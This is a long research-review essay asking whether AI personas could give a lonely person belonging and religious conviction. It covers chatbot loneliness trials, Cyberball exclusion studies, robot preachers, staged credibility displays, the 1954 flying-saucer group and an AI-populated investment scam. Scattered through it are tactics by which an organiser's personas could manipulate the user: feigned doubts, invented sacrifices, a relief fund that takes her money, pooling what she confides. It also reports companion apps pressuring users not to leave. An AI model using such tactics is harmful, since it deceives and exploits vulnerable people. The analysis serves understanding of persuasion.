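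The largest of these trials came from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations with it. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

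Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, though they tended to make people less dependent. Whichever version they were assigned, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

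That last finding attracted the most attention, but it is the one finding that randomisation does not support, because participants chose how long to spend chatting. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, the loneliest people may have chatted most, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for four weeks leaves people better or worse off than using none.

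The short and long studies are compatible, because a companion may relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it over a month. This would benefit the organiser, since the woman would have a reason to return the following Tuesday if her loneliness had come back by then.

### Exclusion from a ball game

An AI companion can comfort someone without making them a member of a group, because membership requires a group that could have excluded them and chose not to. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about AI, mental health and religion, cites earlier work suggesting that conversations with language models meet needs for comfort and emotional security. A therapist can also meet those needs without making the person part of a group.

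Acceptance of that kind is difficult to produce in a short experiment, so psychologists usually study exclusion instead. Their standard method is Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which the participant controls one figure and chooses which of the others to throw to. The program controls the other figures, although participants usually believe that people do. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, Kipling Williams, who helped devise the game, explains that included players get the ball a third of the time. Excluded players get it once or twice at the start and never again. In an early study of 1,486 people from 62 countries, a few minutes of exclusion lowered players' sense of belonging, self-esteem, control and meaning in life.

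In *How low can you go?* (2004), Lisa Zadro, Williams and Rick Richardson reported two experiments testing how far they could strip down the game before exclusion stopped hurting. In the first, they convinced some players that the others were computer-controlled and let the rest believe they were people, then included or excluded each player. In the second, they also told some players that the others, human or computer, were following a script, so players had no reason to take offence at a human who never threw them the ball. Exclusion was about as unpleasant in every version. The researchers concluded that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of being left out.

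*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015), an analysis of 120 Cyberball studies, gives figures for both experiments, the first with 62 participants and the second with 77. On the first measure taken after the game, excluded players scored 1.63 standard deviations worse than included players in one experiment and 1.75 worse in the other. An effect of 1.63 means that the average excluded player felt worse than about 95 per cent of included players. In the first experiment, replacing people with a computer changed the effect by only 0.11 standard deviations.

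That looks like almost no difference between people and machines, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Its 62 participants were split into four groups of about 15, and a study of that size could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation. In the same analysis, the differences between versions of the game were much larger on the last measure taken in each experiment. People and computers may therefore hurt players equally at first but differently once the players have had time to think.

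The pain also fades. Across all 120 studies, the effect averaged 1.36 standard deviations immediately after the game and about half that on the last measure, taken about five minutes later on average. The number of players on the screen did not detectably change the size of the effect. If the same holds for personas, being ignored by eight of them would hurt the woman no more than being ignored by two.

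Physical robots can produce the same reaction. In *Excluded by Robots*, Hadas Erel and colleagues had people play a real ball-tossing game with two robots that had no human features. The robots threw the ball to the participant 10, 33 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. Participants who got it 10 per cent of the time felt rejected, ignored and meaningless. Adults may dislike being left out by robots even if they don't mind disagreeing with them about the length of a line.

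How a person explains being excluded may matter more than the initial hurt. In *Who Ignores You Matters*, Arlinghaus, Mambilla and Maier (2026) compared exclusion by human co-workers, humanoid robots and industrial robots. Exclusion threatened the 117 participants' basic needs, but they interpreted it differently depending on who excluded them. They thought people who left them out disliked them, but suspected a mechanical or programming fault when robots did so. Arlinghaus and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that people treat machines as they treat one another.

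A woman who knows her companions are AI personas could likewise dismiss their coldness as a software fault. She could also dismiss their warmth as programming, though the players who enjoyed preprogrammed praise apparently did not.

These experiments don't prove that machines can satisfy the need to belong, although they are often cited as proof. Each compares excluded players with included ones, usually without a neutral group, so a large difference could mean that exclusion made one group miserable while inclusion did little for the other.

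The results do fit a group that gives its attention selectively. If the personas answered one another warmly but left the woman's remarks unanswered for ten minutes, she might feel excluded even though she knew they were AI. Some of Song and colleagues' participants felt like outsiders among AI agents. Hartgerink and colleagues list greater susceptibility to social influence among the reported effects of exclusion. But in most Cyberball experiments, players think that people are excluding them, and no study has shown that someone excluded by machines would change a belief to be included again.

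### Becoming one of the group

Small cues can lead people to treat a computer as a teammate. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues that Grekin's review describes, each participant wore a blue armband and worked with a computer on a desert survival problem. In one condition, the computer's screen had a blue border, and the participant and computer were called the "blue team". In the other, the border was green, and the participant was called the "blue person". People on the blue team found the computer friendlier, cleverer and more like themselves. They also cooperated with it more and were more likely to follow its suggestions.

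The armbands probably didn't cause all of this. The researchers also reminded the blue team that they depended on the computer, and told the others to concentrate on individual responsibility. The blue team therefore had both a shared name and a shared fate, as most congregations do. An organiser could supply both by giving the Tuesday group a name and a project that its members can only finish together.

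Resemblance helps too. In another of Nass's experiments, Korean men who consulted a computer-generated adviser about risky choices found it more trustworthy and persuasive when it looked Asian than when it looked white. Tsuchiya and Baba cite recent research in which several language-model personas that shared participants' identities could encourage them to donate, and they attribute the effect to a sense of belonging. Donating shows more commitment than answering a questionnaire because the donor gives something up. But people also give to charities they don't want to join, so one gift is weak evidence that the donor felt like a member.

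A much older experiment comes closer to the Tuesday group than any of these. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene passages aloud to the male experimenter, while others had a mild test or none. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was the group in session, but was actually a recording of a very dull conversation about the sexual behaviour of animals. Women who had read the obscene passages rated the discussion and the people in it more highly than the others did.

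In a 1959 experiment, women valued a group more when it had been hard to join, even though the group didn't exist. The usual explanation is that they needed to justify their embarrassment to themselves. This suggests that a synthetic community could be too welcoming. If eight personas adore a woman within five minutes, she has done nothing to earn their acceptance and may value it less. An organiser might do better to have one of them hold back for a month. But the women in the experiment believed the voices they heard belonged to a real group, and they only listened for one session. We don't know whether an initiation would make anyone proud to join a group that she knew was artificial.

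Companies already sell this kind of companionship. In 2023, Character.AI let users talk to several invented characters in one chat. In September 2024, the developer Michael Sayman released SocialAI, an app that resembles Twitter except that the user is the only human on it. The user chooses types of follower, such as fans, sceptics or trolls, and AI accounts of those types reply to everything she posts. Sayman presented the app as a place to feel heard and get support and feedback, rather like a close-knit community.

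SocialAI gives its user attention, but every conversation starts with her and is about her, so she is more like a celebrity than a member. In a congregation, she would spend much of the evening listening to other people's news, and might learn that two members had quarrelled while she was away. Personas could imitate this by talking among themselves and sometimes mentioning things she had missed. It is unclear whether this would make her feel more included or just bore her, since no published trial seems to have measured belonging in an all-AI network over weeks or months.

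The companion trials also can't show whether a group of AI personas would make a user feel she belongs. A group might strengthen the effect of a single companion, because other members can notice her absence, vouch for her and share a joke at her expense. It might also weaken the effect, because eight characters who all remember her birthday could remind her that one system runs them all.

### Doing things together

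Congregations sing, stand, kneel and recite in unison, and moving in time with others tends to make people feel closer to them. One problem with studying this effect is that human partners react to each other. Two people who keep good time may like each other because they did well together rather than because they moved in time.

Bronwyn Tarr, Mel Slater and Emma Cohen avoided this problem in 2018 by using virtual reality. Each participant had a virtual body and moved alongside two other figures, both controlled by software. The researchers secretly adjusted the timing so that the figures moved either in step with the participant or out of step. Participants felt closer to figures who moved in step with them. Because software controlled the figures, their skill or enthusiasm can't explain the difference.

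This is some of the best evidence that an artificial group can create a feeling of closeness, since the study randomised the relevant feature and involved more than one artificial partner. The result still falls well short of belonging. The study compared two kinds of virtual partner, so it doesn't show that moving with them is as good as moving with people. It also depended on bodies, or at least the sight of them. If the Tuesday group meets by text, the woman and the others can say the closing prayer together only in the sense that their messages appear at the same time. With voices they could recite it in unison, and a virtual chapel would let them stand and kneel as well.

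People who watch religious services on a screen are less likely to feel strongly connected to other worshippers than people who attend in person, according to a large American survey that the Pew Research Center published in June 2023. About two thirds of regular in-person worshippers felt a strong connection to the others present. Fewer than a third of regular viewers felt strongly connected to the people attending in person, and fewer still to other people watching from home. Most viewers were still happy with the services they watched.

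The fellow worshippers in Pew's survey were all real, so knowing that others are human does not by itself make someone feel connected to them. The medium matters too, but people choose how to attend, and those with close friends in a church have an extra reason to go in person. Most viewers only watch, and nobody on the screen greets them or asks about their week. The personas would do both. The Tuesday group might create more connection than a broadcast from a real church, and Pew's figures can't rule this out.

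### Being needed

A persona can't depend on the woman as a fellow member can. If she forgets to drive an elderly man to hospital, he may miss his appointment. If she forgets to pray for a persona who says he is having an operation, nobody's health suffers, because there is no operation. The organiser can restart the conversation as though the persona had never asked for prayer. On this view, she can receive kindness from the personas but can't give them anything, so she misses half of what members of a congregation do for each other.

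In one sense, the Tuesday group depends on her more than any church would, because she is its only human member and it has no reason to meet without her. But it depends on her the way a play depends on its audience, and if she understood that, she might feel less like a member.

The obvious reply is that people act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. A widow who cooks every evening for a lodger may feel useful for years even if he secretly throws the food away. Similarly, if a user thinks that a community member called Ruth will have a bad night unless somebody talks to her, the user has the same reason to log on whether Ruth is a real person or an AI persona.

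This reply is strongest when she believes the personas are people. If she knows they are software, she has to feel needed anyway, and some evidence suggests that she might. In a study reported in Imperial College London's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study*, people played Cyberball with an AI agent and another human, who in some games refused to throw the agent the ball. Participants usually tried to compensate by throwing to it more often. Neuroscience News' *People Empathize with Bullied AI Bots* adds that the 244 participants felt more sympathy for the excluded agent, though younger people were less inclined to make up for its exclusion.

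Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone (2025), in *How low can you still go?*, found that just watching a robot being excluded upset people. In the first of three experiments, 140 observers judged an excluded robot unhappier than an included one, and felt worse themselves when they watched the excluded one. In the second, 172 observers reacted to an excluded robot much as they did to an excluded human.

These people responded to an apparent need, which is a step towards feeling needed. But throwing a ball takes a second, and sympathy for a stranger, human or robot, is common. Feeling needed means thinking that a particular person relies on you and would notice if you stopped. The closest commercial example comes from companion apps. In a later paper, De Freitas and colleagues found that many companions respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, sometimes by saying that they need the user. These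 replies kept people chatting for longer, but mainly out of curiosity or anger. The anger looks like reactance, or resistance to being pressured, which suggests that a persona who pleads too openly would drive the woman away.

Religious leaders raised a different objection when Fenton and Shannahan interviewed 28 of them in Britain. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, said that the community people are made for depends on authentic relationships, and that an intimate bond with something that imitates them is "profoundly destructive". That could be true even if the woman felt completely at home, and the loneliness trials neither confirm nor refute it. A rabbi made the more practical point that a bot "cannot hold somebody's hand when they're at the end of their life".

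The rabbi's point also applies in reverse, because the woman can't hold a persona's hand either. She may not notice over an evening, but after a year it might seem strange that none of her eight friends has ever needed a lift, a meal or a visit, or held a funeral she could attend. If the organiser admitted human newcomers and asked her to look after them, somebody would depend on her, and she would be right to feel needed.

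## Whether AI personas can serve as role models of belief

A newcomer who feels at home in a congregation still has to learn how its members live. Someone who was once in her position and now believes can show her how a member prays, explains bad luck or turns down an invitation on a fast day. His example also shows her that a person like her can make the change. And she can judge whether he means it. If he gave up a well-paid casino job for his faith, she has better reason to think him sincere than if he only says that gambling is wrong.

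Suppose Daniel, one of the personas in the Tuesday group, tells this casino story. The organiser can give him whatever background would suit the woman, but Daniel never worked at a casino, so he gave nothing up. How much this matters depends on how much of a role model's influence comes from what he has given up.

### Why a price makes a believer convincing

People learn most of what they know from others, which saves them much trial and error but leaves them open to deception. Language made deception much easier, since anyone can recommend a mushroom they would never eat. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people therefore evolved to watch what a speaker does as well as what he says. They are more likely to adopt his belief if he performs a credibility-enhancing display, an action that would harm or burden someone who did not hold that belief.

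In Henrich's example, someone claims that a blue mushroom is safe and then eats it. A person who really thinks it harmless has no reason to fear eating it, but a liar would be risking his life. Eating the mushroom is therefore evidence that the eater believes the claim, even though he doesn't have to suffer.

Religious claims are much harder to check than a claim that a mushroom is safe to eat, so learners have to rely more on how believers behave. Fasting, celibacy and giving away money make little sense for someone who thinks there is no god to please. Henrich argues that a religion whose members do such things will pass on its beliefs more successfully than one whose members only talk. However, these acts can show only that believers are sincere, and sincere people are often wrong.

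Most of the evidence comes from surveys about childhood. Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester asked Americans how much the people who raised them had acted on their religion. According to *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals* (Turpin, Andersen and Lanman, 2018), those who reported more of this behaviour were more religious and more certain that God exists, even after the researchers allowed for their general religious upbringing. In another survey, researchers attributed part of the difference in belief between Czechs and Slovaks to how much of this behaviour they had seen as children. Dolan (2018) reports a study by Joseph Langston in which people became atheists at a younger age if their religious parents had not practised what they preached.

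These correlations don't show that the displays caused the belief. Jackson, Yam and colleagues point out in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023) that parents who act on their faith also tend to run a more religious household and put more pressure on their children to stay religious. An atheist may also reinterpret his past, as Snow and Phillips's converts did, and remember his parents as greater hypocrites than they were. Even if displays do influence belief, they don't determine it. One of the researchers behind the American survey stressed in an interview with PsyPost that some people see many displays and reject theism, while others see few and embrace it.

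The surveys also concern children and their parents, whereas a convert is usually an adult among people she has only recently met. A 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues is closer to her situation. Local organisers in 58 American towns encouraged residents to install solar panels. Organisers who had installed panels themselves recruited about 63 per cent more households than those who had not. The organisers with panels may also have been keener or better at the job, but the result suggests that adults notice whether an advocate has followed his own advice.

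### Sermons from a robot

Researchers can't easily make a real priest more or less credible, but they can replace him with a machine, as Jackson and colleagues did in two temples and an online experiment.

The first study took place at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar has preached since 2019. Mindar resembles the Buddhist deity of mercy and delivers a 25-minute sermon with lights and sound. The researchers surveyed visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher in an adjacent building, paid them 1,000 yen and let them give any part of it to the temple. In the second study, a robot and a human preached the same sermon on different days at a Taoist temple in Singapore. Visitors there received five Singapore dollars. In the third, American Christians read a sermon written by Jackson, but the researchers told some of them that a preacher had written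 it and others that an AI program had. The participants then imagined hearing it at their own church and rated how committed they would feel.

| Study | Credibility of the preacher or author | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 398 visitors | Human 3.5, robot 3.1 (out of 5) | 80% gave money after the human, 68% after the robot |
| Singapore, 239 visitors | Robot 1.15 points lower (on a 5-point scale) | Donations roughly a quarter lower after the robot |
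| Online, 274 Christians | Human 7.6, AI 4.4 (out of 10) | 6.4 for the human sermon, 5.4 for the AI one (out of 10) |

The Singapore donation figure is calculated from the published statistical model. Visitors there were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple after hearing the robot, and slightly less inclined to pass on the sermon's message.

Jackson and colleagues explain these results by how people think about minds. A robot can't sincerely believe in a god if it can't believe anything, and it can't sacrifice anything through celibacy if it has no desires. In the online experiment, participants attributed far less capacity to think and feel to the AI than to the human author. Those who attributed less of a mind to the author also found the author less credible and less likeable, and expected to feel less committed. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it,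 because the researchers randomly assigned only the label on the sermon, not what participants thought about the author's mind.

The measure of credibility makes this harder to interpret. One of its few statements was that the preacher believes the sermon's message, which anyone who thinks robots have no beliefs must reject. The low scores therefore partly reflect the assumption that machines lack minds. The studies compare a speaker who could be sincere with one who apparently couldn't. That comparison is related to Henrich's theory, but the human preachers made no particular sacrifice in front of their audiences, so the studies don't test whether a sacrifice persuades anyone.

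The two temple studies have different weaknesses. In Kyoto, people chose which building to enter, and 39 per cent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but the two audiences may have differed in other ways. The Singapore study randomised whole days within a two-week period, but its analysis treated visitors as if each had been randomised individually. One unusually generous or quiet day could therefore have affected the result more than the published figures reflect.

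The studies show that a robot inspired less commitment than a human. Despite the paper's title, they can't show that the robot left people less committed than before, because none of them included people who heard no sermon. More than two thirds of Mindar's audience still gave money. Jackson told Cosmos that many people think robots could be effective preachers, though more are unconvinced.

Whether people accept an artificial role model may depend on how credible they find human ones. In Kyoto, hearing Mindar greatly reduced the odds of a donation among visitors who found human preachers highly credible, but made almost no difference among those who found them less credible. If the woman admires the minister at her old church, Daniel will probably seem worse by comparison. If years of scandal have made her distrust the clergy, she may feel she loses little by listening to a machine.

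She might also come to see more of a mind in Daniel than the Christians in the online experiment saw in an AI author. Jackson and colleagues ran that experiment before ChatGPT was released, and participants exchanged no messages with the supposed author. People who generally saw machines as more humanlike found automated preachers more credible, but even they trusted a human more. A year of Tuesday evenings might narrow that gap, but these studies don't show that it would.

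### Sacrifices that never happened

If the woman knows that Daniel is software, his casino story can't work as a credibility-enhancing display, because he had no wages to lose, no body to deprive of food and no old friends to laugh at him. The organiser could risk money and reputation for the faith, but that would show the organiser's sincerity, not Daniel's. This distinction may matter less than it seems, because people apparently judge the institution that uses a machine as well as the machine. In Singapore, visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple as less credible.

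If she thinks Daniel is a person, the same story might persuade her. In a small town, somebody would know whether he had ever worked at the casino, so he could lose his reputation by lying about it. Online, the story fails Henrich's test because a liar risks no more by telling it than an honest person does. People may or may not notice this.

Some evidence suggests that a staged display can persuade. Turpin and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which people were more likely to bet that a counter-intuitive claim was true after a confederate of the experimenters had acted as though he believed it. This presumably worked because the participants saw him make a sacrifice and had no reason to suspect a script.

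Turpin and colleagues tested the effect of a sacrifice that people only read about. They recruited 185 Irish Catholics over the age of 30 and told them the study was about memory for news. Each person read two unrelated stories and then one that depended on their group. One group read about a member of the clergy who had died for others, another about sexual abuse by an unrepentant member of the clergy and the Church's complicity, and a third about cookery. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, their Catholic identity and their rejection of Christian doctrine. They also took a timed test of how readily they associated words such as "God" and "heaven" with "real" or "imaginary".

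Neither the story about the martyr nor the one about abuse reliably changed any of these measures. On the timed test, the group that read about the martyr associated religion with reality more than the cookery group did, and the difference was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. But the group that read about abuse differed from the cookery group in the same direction by almost as much. If the small shift was real, any story about the clergy may have produced it, so it is weak evidence about the effect of sacrifice.

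The participants' memories of their parents, by contrast, did predict their explicit beliefs. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may matter while people are forming their religious attitudes but have little effect afterwards. If so, an organiser would struggle to convert adults with stories of sacrifice. But the participants were already Catholics who had remained so through more than two decades of scandal, and they may have learned to keep such stories separate from their faith. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect. On the general belief scale, the data were compatible with the martyr's story raising belief by nearly seven points, or about four tenths of a standard deviation.

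The first experiment concerned a new claim and the second a faith that people had held since childhood, so together they don't show that people respond to sacrifices they witness and ignore those they hear about. Reported actions had some influence in survey experiments by Kraft-Todd's team, where people who only read that an organiser had installed solar panels were more interested in installing them. But solar panels are a much smaller commitment than a faith, and buyers can check the benefit on their electricity bill.

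An organiser could also fake a sacrifice that the woman believes she has witnessed. Suppose the group starts a relief fund, and she watches each of the eight personas put in 200 dollars before giving 200 dollars herself. If the organiser controls both the personas' money and the fund, he gets their contributions back, and she is the only one who loses any money.

### Watching an AI change its mind

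A role model who once shared a newcomer's objections and has since overcome them can also help, by showing that the newcomer might overcome them too. Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested a small version of this in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, with 480 Japanese adults and an AI agent called Yuu.

Each participant joined a text chat about eating regular or balanced meals. One agent, powered by GPT-4.1, tried to persuade the participant over five turns. In three of the four conditions, Yuu took part as a second listener. The screen labeled Yuu a "dialogue agent" and gave it a robot icon, but placed its messages on the participant's side of the conversation. Yuu raised doubts in the first two turns, and from the third turn either began to agree with the persuader or continued to resist.

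In two conditions, Yuu and the participant first had a short friendly chat about exercise, sleep or housework, without the persuader. Yuu was openly artificial, but in one such chat it falsely claimed to pile things up on its desk and to keep old T-shirts for cleaning.

Sasaki and Inaba measured attitudes on a five-point scale before and after the conversation. The table gives the average change in each condition compared with the change among people who talked only to the persuader, calculated from the differences the paper reports.

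| What Yuu did | Change compared with the persuader alone |
|---|---|
| Chatted first, then came round | 0.27 points more |
| Came round without chatting first | 0.16 points less |
| Chatted first, but never came round | 0.36 points less |

Only the last of these differences was statistically reliable. A companion who stayed doubtful made people harder to persuade, as one would expect if Yuu had become their ally. But a companion who was persuaded did not reliably make people easier to persuade than having no companion. Sasaki and Inaba conclude that a persuaded agent promotes attitude change, which is true compared with an agent who remains unpersuaded. The result is inconclusive on what an organiser would want to know, which is whether Daniel adds anything to a good sermon.

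When Yuu changed its mind, people who had first had a friendly chat with it changed by 0.43 points more than those who had not, a reliable difference. This partly resembles Lofland and Stark's account, in which converts came to accept the opinions of people they already liked. The result also suggests that an openly artificial persona can claim a daily life it doesn't have without losing its influence, although the experiment did not vary those claims separately.

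Participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each turn. Their ratings jumped at the third turn, when Yuu was persuaded. But in the first two turns they were lower than the ratings of people who talked to the persuader alone, so part of the jump may have only reversed the effect of Yuu's earlier doubts. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, while rereading the conversation, and rated Yuu's acceptance at the same time. They had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, so some may have guessed that the researchers expected the two sets of ratings to move together.

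The main measure is also flawed. Participants reported how they actually ate beforehand, but afterwards they reported how they would like to eat. Most people want to eat more healthily than they do, so scores would probably have risen without any persuasion. The groups can still be compared with each other, but the change within any one group is weak evidence of persuasion. The researchers did not check what participants ate afterwards.

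Yuu's change of mind resembles a convert's testimony in one respect, because a testimony often begins with doubts that the listener shares. Yuu even has an advantage, since the participant sees the doubts firsthand instead of taking the speaker's word for them. But Yuu gave in after three turns, on a subject about which hardly anyone disagrees, and lost nothing, whereas a testimony usually describes months of struggle and a changed life. If Daniel abandoned his objections to the doctrine as quickly, the woman might find the switch as abrupt as some of Lee and Lee's participants found Yuu's, and decide that he had never held those objections seriously.

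### Learning from people who never existed

One reply to Henrich is that people copy characters they know are invented. Christians have learned from the Good Samaritan for two thousand years without needing evidence that he existed. A character doesn't have to be sincere to show that a way of life is possible and what it looks like from day to day.

Fiction may even influence large decisions. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied Brazilian soap operas, whose heroines usually had one child or none. As their network reached new areas, women there had fewer children. The network did not expand at random, so other changes might have contributed. But parents in those areas also named their children after the characters more often. Viewers could take a woman with a small family as a model without believing she existed.

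A field experiment in Rwanda suggests that personas may be limited as role models of belief. Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had some communities listen for a year to a radio drama about reconciliation between two groups, and others to one about health. Those who heard the reconciliation drama changed their views of how people around them behaved and should behave, for example about marriage between groups. They also became readier to voice disagreement, but their personal beliefs changed very little. If the same is true of a faith, an invented believer might teach the woman how members of the group behave without convincing her that their god exists. The listeners had also heard the drama together and talked about it, so real neighbours may have caused part of the effect.

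Virtual influencers are closer to AI personas, because they address their followers directly and seem to live alongside them. The best known is Miquela, a computer-generated young woman who appeared on Instagram in 2016 and has attracted millions of followers. In 2022, Sean Sands and colleagues reported that people were as willing to follow an AI influencer as a human one, although they trusted it less. Following an account is a very small commitment, but this finding fits the idea that people can take an interest in a model they don't consider sincere.

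Followers seem less tolerant when an invented character claims to have suffered. In 2019, Miquela's creators released a video in which she described being sexually assaulted during a shared car ride. Many viewers were angry that a company had attributed a real trauma to a character who could not experience it. A persona known to be artificial might provoke the same anger by claiming to have made sacrifices for God.

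The organiser could avoid this by having Daniel speak as a character. He could then honestly show the woman how a member might get through a fast day or explain the faith to a sceptical sister, without claiming that he had ever been hungry. She would need to meet a human believer to see an example of someone who had really given something up.

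## Cases in which a believer's companions were planted or artificial

A few real cases resemble the Tuesday group more closely than any experiment does. The people in them spent weeks or months with planted or artificial companions, and some risked their jobs, savings or reputations on their beliefs.

### The flying-saucer group of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a suburb of Chicago, believed that beings from other planets sent her messages by moving her hand as she wrote. In 1954 they told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would first rescue her and her followers. Her most important followers were Lillian Laughead and her husband Charles, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre. They ran a discussion group in East Lansing, and Charles lost his job shortly before the predicted date because he promoted Martin's teachings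 too aggressively.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter read about the prophecy in a newspaper. They expected that when it failed, committed believers who had one another's support would keep their faith and try harder to recruit, because each new believer would make the belief seem more likely to be right. They and several paid assistants joined the group posing as believers. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the believers behaved as they expected. A year later, Festinger used the case in the book that set out his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with the facts.

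Kelly (2025) argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew it. He drew on recently opened research notes from Festinger's archive, which also record what the planted believers did and how the real ones responded. This makes the group the nearest historical case to a synthetic community.

Kelly's article names eight covert researchers: the three authors and five assistants, one of whom arrived only on Christmas Day. Festinger later put the group at 25 to 30 people, so eight would be roughly a quarter to a third, although the researchers were split between two towns. They probably made up a larger share of the convinced members. The 1956 book counted 33 people at the East Lansing meetings, of whom only eight were heavily committed and 18 were hardly members. Dawson (1999) notes that several sociologists had already distrusted the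 book because so many of the followers were researchers.

The believers took these arrivals as signs. Liz Williams, one of the assistants, told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood. When she saw how much this impressed them, she emphasized the flood more. Martin repeated the stories of Williams and another assistant, Frank Nall, as independent confirmation that something was drawing strangers to the movement, although the same three psychologists had sent both assistants. A follower in Chicago was equally struck by the arrival of two more assistants.

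A newcomer didn't even have to claim anything. Marsh Ray, the assistant who came on Christmas Day, refused to give guidance, but Martin asked him to bless the meal and told him his coming had made it their happiest Christmas.

### What "Brother Henry" did

Riecken had the most influence. At a meeting in November, the members played music and meditated while they waited for him. Martin introduced him as Brother Henry and asked whether he had a message for them. She later told him that he was God's favourite son. He encouraged this by claiming to belong to two spiritual brotherhoods, and wrote in his notes that he could have taken over the movement if he had brought it any message at all.

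On the night of 20 December the group waited for a saucer that didn't come. When Martin produced a message to explain the failure, Riecken mocked it and walked out. Charles Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead answered with a long speech about everything he had given up. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken then went back inside, looking ecstatic, and announced that Laughead had dispelled all his doubts. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and began to write. Her new message said that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

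Kelly concludes that Riecken drove both Laughead's speech and this "Christmas message". The notes are strong evidence that he influenced both, but Martin had been trying to explain the failure before he intervened. When an earlier saucer failed to appear on 17 December, the group had decided that it was only a practice. Martin might well have found another explanation without Riecken, though perhaps not one that the others accepted so readily.

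Riecken strengthened Laughead's faith by playing a wavering believer rather than by agreeing with him, so his method was hardly social proof. It gave Laughead a reason to defend the faith aloud to someone who seemed to need him. A persona in the Tuesday group could do the same by confessing a doubt and asking the woman for help with it. She would then argue for the doctrine herself and see her argument succeed.

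Williams also pretended to receive written messages from extraterrestrials for a woman in East Lansing. This deception was less skilful, and the woman doubted Williams's powers. Williams regretted not having gathered more inside information from the Chicago members. An organiser of AI personas could avoid this problem by giving each persona everything that a believer has told any of the others.

### How long the belief lasted

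*When Prophecy Fails* describes a change from secrecy to publicity. Before the predicted date, the group turned away most reporters. After the Christmas message, it telephoned newspapers and invited people to hear carols on Christmas Eve, when the saucers might yet arrive. The book acknowledges that several people drifted away, but it calls the faith of Martin and the Laugheads "firm, unshaken and lasting". It attributes the group's breakup to outside pressure. Martin left the area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads had to fight for custody of their children.

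Kelly disputes both the increase in recruiting and the lasting faith. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead had published the prophecy in a magazine, the couple had sent Martin's messages to flying-saucer enthusiasts, and the messages had told her to spread the news. But by Christmas Day, Ray saw no recruiting. A few days later, a young follower told him that the younger members felt let down.

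In 1955 Martin told a magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She led other followers for decades, but the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled contain no defense of the prophecy or the Christmas message. Kelly accepts that members kept believing for up to several days after the failure. An earlier article in Discover had reached much the same view of everyone except Martin, who seemed unfazed to its author.

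His case is weaker for some of the recruiting he cites, which took place on 18 and 19 December, after the first saucer had failed to arrive. Festinger and his colleagues could have counted that recruiting as a response to disappointment. But disappointment doesn't explain the letters, articles and messages from April to October.

The evidence that belief ended is also more ambiguous than Kelly suggests. Charles Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. This could be a retreat or, as the original theory predicts, a new interpretation that rescues the prophecy. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, and they and Martin continued to believe in psychic messages from space. He answers that they had believed in such messages beforehand, so only the prophecy counts as a test. His answer is fair if the question is whether Festinger was right,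 but for conversion it matters more that their basic commitments survived the failure of one prediction.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* objected that if Festinger's team saw their prediction fail and then campaigned for their theory anyway, as Kelly says, they behaved as the theory predicts disappointed believers will. But the team also had careers to protect, which would explain the same conduct without dissonance.

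A study of another group supports Kelly's general point. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) tried to replicate *When Prophecy Fails* by following a Baha'i sect whose leader had predicted nuclear war for 29 April 1980, but they reported contrary findings. According to Kelly, the failed prediction reduced the sect's size, conviction and enthusiasm.

The 1954 case shows that real believers can accept fake ones completely, but it can't show that fake members create faith, because the researchers joined people who already believed. Luke Lyman, a journalist who read the files, found that the observers privately called Martin's followers "idiots" and "pigs", while the followers treated the observers as friends and even as holy men. The observers' support didn't preserve the belief. On 7 January 1955 Riecken was still presenting himself as an "earthly verifier" who checked members' accounts for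 the space beings, but the date of the prophecy had passed and the group was already falling apart. His support might have had a more lasting effect on a faith that made no checkable predictions.

### Investment groups with one real member

In January 2026 the security company Check Point described a fraud in which nearly everyone around the victim was fake. A text message, apparently from a well-known financial firm, promised returns of more than 70 per cent and led to a WhatsApp group with about 90 members, who chatted in fluent Hebrew. Two "experts" with AI-generated photographs answered questions and posted market reports. The other members asked convenient questions, thanked the experts and celebrated their profits, and some wrote to the victim privately to offer encouragement.

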